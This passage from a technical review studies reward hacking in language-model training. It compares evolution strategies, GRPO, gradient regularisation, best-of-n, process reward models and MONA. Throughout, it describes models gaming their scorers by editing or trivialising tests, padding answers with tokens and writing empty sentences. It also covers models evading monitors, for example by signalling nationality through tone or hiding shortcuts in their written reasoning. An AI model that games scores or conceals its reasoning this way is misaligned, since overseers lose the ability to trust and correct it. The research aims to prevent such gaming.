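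| GRPO, KL weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | sometimes |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | no |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | no |

ES scored about as well as GRPO, varied much less between runs and stayed closer to the starting model's output probabilities. But raising GRPO's KL weight from 0.01 to 0.0167 stopped it from producing nonsense, and it then scored nearly as well as the better ES setting. In this task, the practical advantage of ES was that it didn't require a search for the right KL weight.

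The result doesn't generalize far beyond this task. The table includes eight ES runs, and finding no gaming in eight runs is compatible with a true gaming rate of up to about 31%. Qiu and colleagues didn't report how many answers were correct, and used KL divergence as a proxy for whether the model had kept its abilities. A model that answered "Rome" to the question about France would have scored almost perfectly without writing nonsense. Training also hadn't pushed the score to its limit, since even a score of 0.919 means that responses missed the target length by 162 characters on average.

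Any one-character response to "3 + 5 =" gets a perfect score, so a model that writes nonsense could still score well after large changes to its weights. That makes it less likely that ES avoided nonsense because the noise it adds to the weights would have broken the exploit. Greedy decoding may be a simpler explanation, because the starting model's most likely short answer is probably the right one.

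### A million points in Q*bert

The Atari experiments of Chrabaszcz and colleagues show that ES can find a fragile exploit and keep it. In Q*bert, the player scores points by jumping between platforms. In one of three runs of canonical ES, the agent completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, the game didn't advance to the second level, and the agent collected nearly a million points before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know what causes the bug.

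In 30 evaluations with the same weights but different starting conditions, the final policy scored low 22 times. Its average was still 263,242 points, while the next-best run of either version of ES averaged 16,673. An exploit that usually fails can therefore beat reliable play on average if it scores high enough when it works. Pass/fail scores limit this effect, because an exploit can't score higher than an honest success. A coding agent whose exploit works in 8 of 30 attempts would score lower than one that honestly repairs a third of the bugs.

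The 30 evaluations all used the same weights, so they don't measure how narrow the exploit was in weight space. Lehman and colleagues left open whether policies that are robust to noise in their weights are also robust to changes in the environment, and on some games even the best policies of Chrabaszcz and colleagues were not robust to such changes. There is better evidence in how canonical ES makes each new policy, which is by taking a weighted average of 50 noisy copies. The policy made this way could still exploit the bug, so the exploit must have survived some movement of the weights.

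Canonical ES also doesn't need good scores across a neighbourhood, because it scores each copy on a single episode and uses only the best 50 of 798. If an exploit works for one copy in sixteen, those copies can make up nearly all of the 50, however badly the others do. An ES update that uses every copy counts the failures too. The three runs that used such an update didn't find the bug, but neither did the other two runs of canonical ES, so this comparison is weak evidence about which version games the score more.

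Other evolutionary methods depend even less on how well neighbouring weights score. The genetic algorithm that Lehman and colleagues tested kept only the top 5% of its population, and its networks were the least robust in their comparison. Prompt evolution doesn't perturb weights at all. When Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA with exploitable scores, the evolved prompts described the exploits in plain language. This makes the gaming easier to correct, because a person can delete those instructions. Doing so improved the model's behaviour and kept the legitimate performance gains.

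### Exploits that survive noise

Many exploits of language-model scorers are broad, meaning that they survive small changes to the model's weights. Wang and colleagues list long-windedness, flattery, excessive politeness and formatting tricks among the features that raise scores without improving the answer. A model that has learned to write long answers will still write them after a small change to its weights. If the scorer adds a fixed amount for every extra word, and noise makes some copies wordier and others terser by the same amount, the copies score as well on average as the model itself, so ES does not push the model away from the exploit. The same is true of editing the tests once the model does it reliably.

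Noise may even disrupt an honest solution more often than a shortcut that games the score. Suppose noise gives each step of a solution a 2% chance of failing. A 30-step repair then succeeds in 55% of the noisy copies, while a three-step shortcut succeeds in 94%. ES would therefore favour the shortcut, even though both score 1 without noise.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES behaves differently from reinforcement learning because noise in the weights smooths a jagged score, but they acknowledge that there is no direct evidence for this yet.

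### Policy gradients that seek flat regions

Ackermann and colleagues add a preference for flatness to policy-gradient training. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

J(θ) − γ·‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty on long gradients. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but a sharp peak has steep sides, so the penalty steers training away from it.

To apply the penalty, the learner computes the gradient g, moves the weights by a small amount ε·g and computes a second gradient g′ from the same responses. It then updates the original weights in the direction

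g − c·(g′ − g)/ε,

where c depends on γ. On eight processors, this raised the time for an update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so a complete training step took only about 1% longer.

The argument for the method starts from pairs of similar responses. If two responses differ only in a few extra brackets and a judge gives one of them 1 and the other 5, the judge is almost certainly wrong about at least one. Ackermann and colleagues make this precise by assuming that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between responses. Two responses within a distance δ can then differ in true reward by at most L·δ. Let P be the probability that the policy produces a pair this close whose scores differ by more than some larger amount K. The scorer's error in predicting preferences then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

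2·(s(K) − s(L·δ))²·P, where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

They also prove that flatter maxima in weight space lower the upper limit on how often a policy can produce such pairs. This part of the proof applies to continuous actions with Gaussian noise, not to tokens.

In the paper's clearest experiment, two Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K using either an ordinary answer checker or a language model as judge. The judge, which had 1.5 billion parameters, saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy after training.

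| Scorer and trained model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker, 0.5 billion weights | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer checker, 1.5 billion weights | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion weights | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion weights | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to inflate the judge's ratings with excess brackets and made-up HTML tags. The ratings rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then declined. The gradient norm also grew as the gaming began, as expected if the exploit was a sharp peak in the reward.

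Another experiment comes closer to testing whether exploits are narrow. While training a billion-parameter model to summarise posts, Ackermann and colleagues repeatedly tried 32 random perturbations of its weights and recorded the largest drop in score. When this drop shrank, the reward model also became more accurate on the responses the model was producing. But this was a single run in which they periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty, and both quantities may have followed that cycle.

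A policy-gradient method can therefore get the kind of protection that Qiu and colleagues attribute to ES. This suggests that flatness matters more than the absence of gradients. The result doesn't show that ES has the same effect, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't train with ES. Also, a small gradient is a different measure of flatness from a high average score among noisy copies.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat region where the scorer is wrong. If many similar bad responses all get high scores, gradient regularisation could even cause gaming, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They didn't see this happen. They also note that the true reward in mathematics may not change smoothly, since one wrong digit can ruin an answer, so a correct answer can be a sharp peak too.

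### Restricting updates to trusted directions

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an exploit that gradient regularisation only delayed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompts, and measured true performance on problems without the loophole. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the training score levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 updates as the model learned to use the loophole.

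Their own method begins with a short period of supervised training on clean data. A singular value decomposition of the resulting weight changes then finds the K directions in which each matrix's output changed most. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces the gradient G for that matrix with

U·Λ·Uᵀ·G,

where the columns of U are the K trusted directions and Λ gives more weight to those that changed most during the clean training. The update discards everything outside these directions.

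| Method | Best true score | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

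Sharpness-aware minimisation, which also favours flat regions, failed too. The training score reached 0.9, so the loophole must have worked on most problems. That suggests it was probably a broad exploit, which favouring flat regions shouldn't prevent. But Deng and colleagues didn't measure how flat the region was, and a stronger penalty might have worked better.

The table makes the protection look more lasting than it was for the versions with 5 and 10 directions. Two passes take about 190 updates at the reported batch sizes, and these versions avoided the loophole only until about update 200. The version with one direction avoided it for all 400 updates shown. The evidence comes from one model and one loophole, and Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary.

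Their method also needs clean examples of honest learning. Flatness methods don't, but they can't distinguish a broad exploit from a broad honest solution. The random drift in ES moves the weights in every direction, which is nearly the opposite of restricting the update.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection optimises a score without changing any weights. The model writes n responses and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared this method with PPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. They then optimised a language model's responses against the proxies and used the large reward model to measure true quality.

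They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n = 1,000 gives a d of about 2.4. The true score, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)
- PPO: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best n is about 148, and selecting from 24 million responses is no better than taking one at random. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the true score fell.

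As KL divergence increased, PPO both improved and damaged the true score much more slowly than best-of-n did. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked similar, although PPO had a larger gap between proxy and true score at first and later reached a higher peak true score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The low KL divergence of ES in the conciseness result therefore shows that its outputs stayed closer to the starting model's, but not that ES exploited the score less.

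Some of the gap between proxy and true score comes from selection itself. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. A response that scores x above average on the proxy is then better by only

x·Var(true score)/(Var(true score) + Var(noise))

on average. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is false. Noise of this kind can't make the true score fall as the proxy score rises, so the downturn needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues think it comes mainly from responses unlike those the proxy learned from.

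Gao et al. found that a KL penalty didn't improve PPO's true score at a given KL divergence and had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings, and Qiu et al. and Ackermann et al. found instead that a KL penalty reduced gaming.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. With quality measured by GPT-4's judgments, the curve used for PPO fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic fit in KL divergence. Correcting for response length didn't fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

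Best-of-n uses no gradients and still over-optimises its proxy, so removing gradients isn't enough to prevent gaming. But Gao and colleagues didn't test evolution strategies, which average over a neighbourhood of weights, unlike best-of-n and PPO. Their results therefore don't rule out that evolution strategies game the score less.

### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would vary flatness and the use of gradients separately, starting from the same model.

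| Training method | Differentiates the policy | Favours flat regions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | no |
| GRPO with gradient regularisation | yes | yes |
| ES with small noise, using every copy | no | barely |
| ES with large noise, using every copy | no | yes |

A fifth group would use ES that keeps only the best few copies, to measure how much this selection weakens the effect. Each ES group would need one version with greedy decoding and one that samples tokens as GRPO does, because the difference in decoding alone might explain the conciseness result.

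*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) partly follows this design, comparing reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search that uses the same reward function. But that search evolves written strategies and keeps the highest scorers, so the comparison can't test an argument about neighbourhoods of weights.

The tasks should include both narrow and broad exploits, equally rare in the starting model and equally well rewarded. A narrow exploit might be an exact string of symbols that fools a judge, and a broad one might be writing long answers to earn a length bonus. A second scorer, not used to train or tune any of the methods, would measure true performance.

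Researchers should compare the methods at equal training scores, not at equal KL divergence or after equal numbers of updates, and include every run that gamed the score. Four runs per method are too few. Researchers would need roughly 20 runs of each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that games the score in half its runs from one that does so in a tenth.

Researchers should also add noise to the weights of the finished models and record how quickly the exploits and the honest solutions stop working, to test directly whether exploits are narrower. If they are, and large-noise ES and regularised GRPO both game the score less than small-noise ES and unregularised GRPO, flatness is the likely cause. If ES games the score just as little with small noise, something other than flatness must be the cause, and the versions that sample tokens would show whether it is greedy decoding.

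## Whether scoring steps instead of outcomes reduces gaming

Scoring each step can reduce gaming but doesn't eliminate it. A step score could penalise the coding agent for editing a test file as it happens, whereas a final score of 1 doesn't show the edit. But agents gamed step rewards long before modern language models existed, and language models now game the networks that score their reasoning. The best results come from a method that scores steps and also stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. However, this restriction prevents the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise.

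### Riding in circles

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. If each metre of progress earns one point, a circle 40 metres across earns about 40 points on the half that approaches the goal and loses nothing on the other half. A straight ride to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points in total. The circling agent matches that in 25 laps and earns more with each further lap.

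The boat-racing agent that circled for power-ups was playing CoastRunners, a game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described how the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

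Scoring the whole trajectory wouldn't have helped in CoastRunners. The final score is the sum of the points earned along the way, so an agent trained only on that total would also have a reason to circle. More frequent rewards showed the agent sooner which actions earned points, but the game gave points for hitting targets rather than for finishing the race.

*What Broke & Why* warns of the same problem in current web agents. An agent rewarded for each step may keep filling in form fields and never submit the form.

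### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add step rewards without creating such loops. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This is called potential-based shaping. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the bonuses over a trajectory add up to

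Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, all trajectories from the same start get the same total bonus, so the best policy stays the best. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding away would lose as much bonus as riding back gains, so a lap would add nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environments.

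Shaping can still speed up learning. When the original score R is given only at the end of the trajectory, the total reward from step t onwards becomes R − Φ(s_t). The potential therefore acts as a baseline, much like the value function in PPO.

Potential-based shaping is safe because it doesn't change which policies are optimal, but for the same reason it can't correct a wrong score. Suppose the designer sets the potential to 0.5 once the coding agent has opened the faulty file, and to 0 at the start and end. An agent that repairs the code honestly gets 0.5 for opening the file, then loses 0.5 at the end and gets the test score of 1, for a total of 1. An agent that edits the tests without opening the file also gets 1. Shaping may help the agent discover the honest repair first, but it gives the repair no lasting advantage.

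### Models that score each reasoning step

A process reward model is a neural network that reads a solution up to a given step and estimates whether that step is correct or useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives one common reward for step t:

r_t = log q(step t is correct | the question and the steps so far),

where q is the network's estimated probability. These models are meant to catch the fabricated arguments that, as Wang and colleagues note, can pass a final-answer check.

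The first comparisons partly supported step scoring. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared step feedback with outcome feedback on the GSM8K math problems. Outcome feedback produced about as many correct final answers as step feedback and needed less labelling. But correct reasoning required step feedback, or a learned reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct answers, their methods cut the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier results.

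In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. They used it to choose among 1,860 finished solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Its choices were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for majority voting. The experiment showed that step scores can identify good solutions, but it didn't test what happens when a policy learns to raise those scores.

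The developers of DeepSeek-R1 decided against a process reward model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they suggested that checkable answers gave enough signal and that scoring steps would lead to its own kind of gaming. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly describes outcome checks as hard to game if the verifier is trustworthy, and process reward models as learned approximations that can be biased or wrong.

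### Training against a process reward model

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the mathematics competition AIME 2024. They tried two process reward models, one at a time, as the only source of reward.

With the smaller scorer, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The model learned to write elaborate, faulty solutions. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematical error for the scorer to penalise.

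To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing their mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the total gain of 0.395, or 43%. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but that doesn't mean the reasoning was correct.

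The scorers also missed errors when no model was being trained against them. Inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.15 on average, though it lowered Qwen's by 0.78. A search found 100 tokens that raised the small Skywork model's average score on faulty solutions from 0.237 to 0.954. These tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", worked nearly as well on solutions to problems from the following year's competition. The same attack barely changed the larger Skywork model's scores and failed on Qwen, although GRPO exploited Qwen easily.

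The training experiment was a hard test, because a model with 1.5 billion weights can legitimately solve very few AIME problems. Tiwari and colleagues also reduced each response's step scores to one number, the last score for Skywork and the lowest for Qwen, and GRPO gave every token in the response the same advantage. The result therefore shows that these scorers are poor training targets, but it doesn't show whether crediting each step separately would have helped.

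### When step rewards rise and outcomes fall

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, did credit steps separately. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, a job that can take more than 60 turns. A language model judged the usefulness of each turn, and other scorers graded the finished edit. The advantage of turn t in run i was

A_{i,t} = A_i + λ·(r_{i,t} − μ_t)/σ_t,

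where A_i is GRPO's usual advantage for the outcome, r_{i,t} is the judge's score for the turn, and μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the same turn in other runs of the same task. The weight λ was 0.5.

At first, the turn scores improved the agent's tool use and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later in training, the agent reasoned for too long and made redundant tool calls. Its turn scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. The second term in the formula reinforces any turn that the judge prefers to its counterparts in other runs, whether or not that turn improves the finished trailer.

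Zhao and colleagues fixed this by reducing λ to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. The overall score was then 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on outcomes alone and 0.284 before training. Most of the benefit came from the longest task, adding sound and transitions. The score on that task was 0.201 with outcomes alone, 0.239 with a constant λ and 0.293 when λ was reduced to zero. On the three shorter tasks, using turn scores and reducing their weight this way improved on outcome-only training by at most 10.4%.

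These results suggest that step scores are most useful early in training, before the agent has learned to exploit them. The evidence has two weaknesses. The team repeated the evaluations but doesn't report repeating the training runs. The same language model also graded the longest task during training and in the final test, so some of the gain on that task could come from the agent learning what that model scores highly.

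*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same problem in a model trained to write critiques. The model was rewarded for matching the points in human critiques. When the reward counted only how many human points were covered, the model wrote far too many points. When the reward also penalised unmatched points, the model eventually repeated the same points, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the scorer to check for repetition.

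Another option is to give step rewards only when the whole task succeeds. This stops the web agent from earning reward by endlessly filling in fields, but *What Broke & Why* notes that it also removes the step rewards when every attempt fails, which is when the agent most needs them. The guide recommends a loose condition early in training and a strict one once the agent sometimes succeeds. It also recommends applying safety penalties even to failed attempts.

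### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change how rewards reinforce actions as well as what receives a score. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action to increase its own reward plus all later rewards. MONA trains each action to increase only

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this judgment without seeing what the action leads to.

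MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps work together to earn an undeserved score. If the coding agent weakens a test and later passes it, ordinary training reinforces the weakening because the pass came afterwards. Under MONA, the edit gets credit only for its own immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the edit as cheating, as long as it sees no reason to approve it.

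Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned a reward for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The experiment included ten runs of each method.

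In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to accept or reject the loan. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow matched that decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise, but changing the nationality in an application greatly reduced the accuracy of the model's decisions. The same change had no effect on the model trained with MONA.

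The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent can score twice by first blocking the camera's view with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a version trained with PPO. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never used this exploit and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

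In each setting, ordinary training used the same step scores as MONA and still produced gaming, so scoring the steps wasn't enough to prevent it. The gaming disappeared when later rewards stopped reinforcing earlier actions.

### What MONA doesn't prevent and what it costs

MONA does not prevent single-step exploits. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also choose actions that merely look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step exploits are usually easier to detect, and they advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

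How well MONA prevents gaming also depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the approval for the rewritten application depended on how that decision turned out. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. The more approval depends on real outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

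However, an agent trained with MONA can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players first thought was a mistake. Training with MONA would probably have discouraged it. In theory, MONA with perfect approval finds the best policy, but perfect approval requires an overseer who already knows the value of every action. If the overseer knows only how well an expert would do from each situation, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

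Designers can train each action on the next few rewards instead of all later ones. In the Camera Dropbox environment, extending this horizon generally improved performance but also made gaming more likely. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, because developers can still detect and fix most gaming.

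Heath tried replacing the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple learned classifiers. The best run showed no gaming, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to cheat. This leaves open whether MONA can work with the imperfect overseers that developers would have.

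### A penalty on written reasoning

A developer who can read a model's reasoning might penalise the model for planning to cheat. Google did this by accident in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

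| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms | fell 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | rose 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The penalty taught the model to write less about its shortcuts, but not to take fewer. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in discussion.

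The model also hid its reasoning in the loan experiment, but the monitor's penalty was probably not the cause. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still concealed it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. Google's comparison run therefore gives better evidence that penalising written reasoning can make a model conceal it.

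A penalty that leads a model to conceal its gaming can be worse than no penalty, because it removes a way to detect the gaming. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the run to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Which of these remedies ES can use

ES gives each perturbed copy of the policy one score, so it has to combine step scores into a total and loses the information about how much each step contributed. Potential-based shaping therefore doesn't help ES. Without discounting, the shaping bonuses add the same constant to the score of every copy that starts from the same state, and subtracting the mean score removes that constant.

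Process reward models are easier to use. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a method that combines the average step score and a score for the final answer into one reward for the response. ES could use this reward directly, and fewer copies would tie because those with wrong answers could still receive different rewards. But each way of combining step scores can be gamed in its own way.

| How the step scores become one number | What can raise it without better work |
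|---|---|
| Sum of positive scores | Adding more steps |
| Average | Surrounding an error with trivial correct steps |
| Lowest score | Saying little that could be wrong |
| Last score | Ending convincingly after faulty reasoning |

If correct steps score 1 and wrong ones 0, a five-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.8. Adding fifteen trivial correct steps raises the average to 0.95. The model that learned to write one empty sentence exploited the lowest-score rule, which does not depend on GRPO. ES could also phase out the step scores during training, as Zhao and colleagues did, by reducing their weight in the total.

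ES in its usual form can't use MONA, because it rewards each copy for everything that happens in the episode. In the programming experiment, the test-writing score had a weight of 0.1. A copy that writes thorough tests and passes 60% of them scores 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, while one that writes trivial tests and passes them all scores 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so ES moves towards trivial tests. MONA would reward both sets of tests equally, since both earn the full reward for validity and correctness.

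A modified version of ES could follow MONA's rule by making every episode one step long. The unperturbed policy would produce a set of situations, and each perturbed copy would take a single action in each one. A copy's score would be its immediate reward and approval, averaged over those actions. No copy could benefit from setting up a later exploit, because the next situation wouldn't depend on its action. For a language model, the situations could be saved transcripts, although tasks that change files or websites would also need saved environments. This version seems to be untested, and it would give up the theoretical advantage of ES in long episodes.
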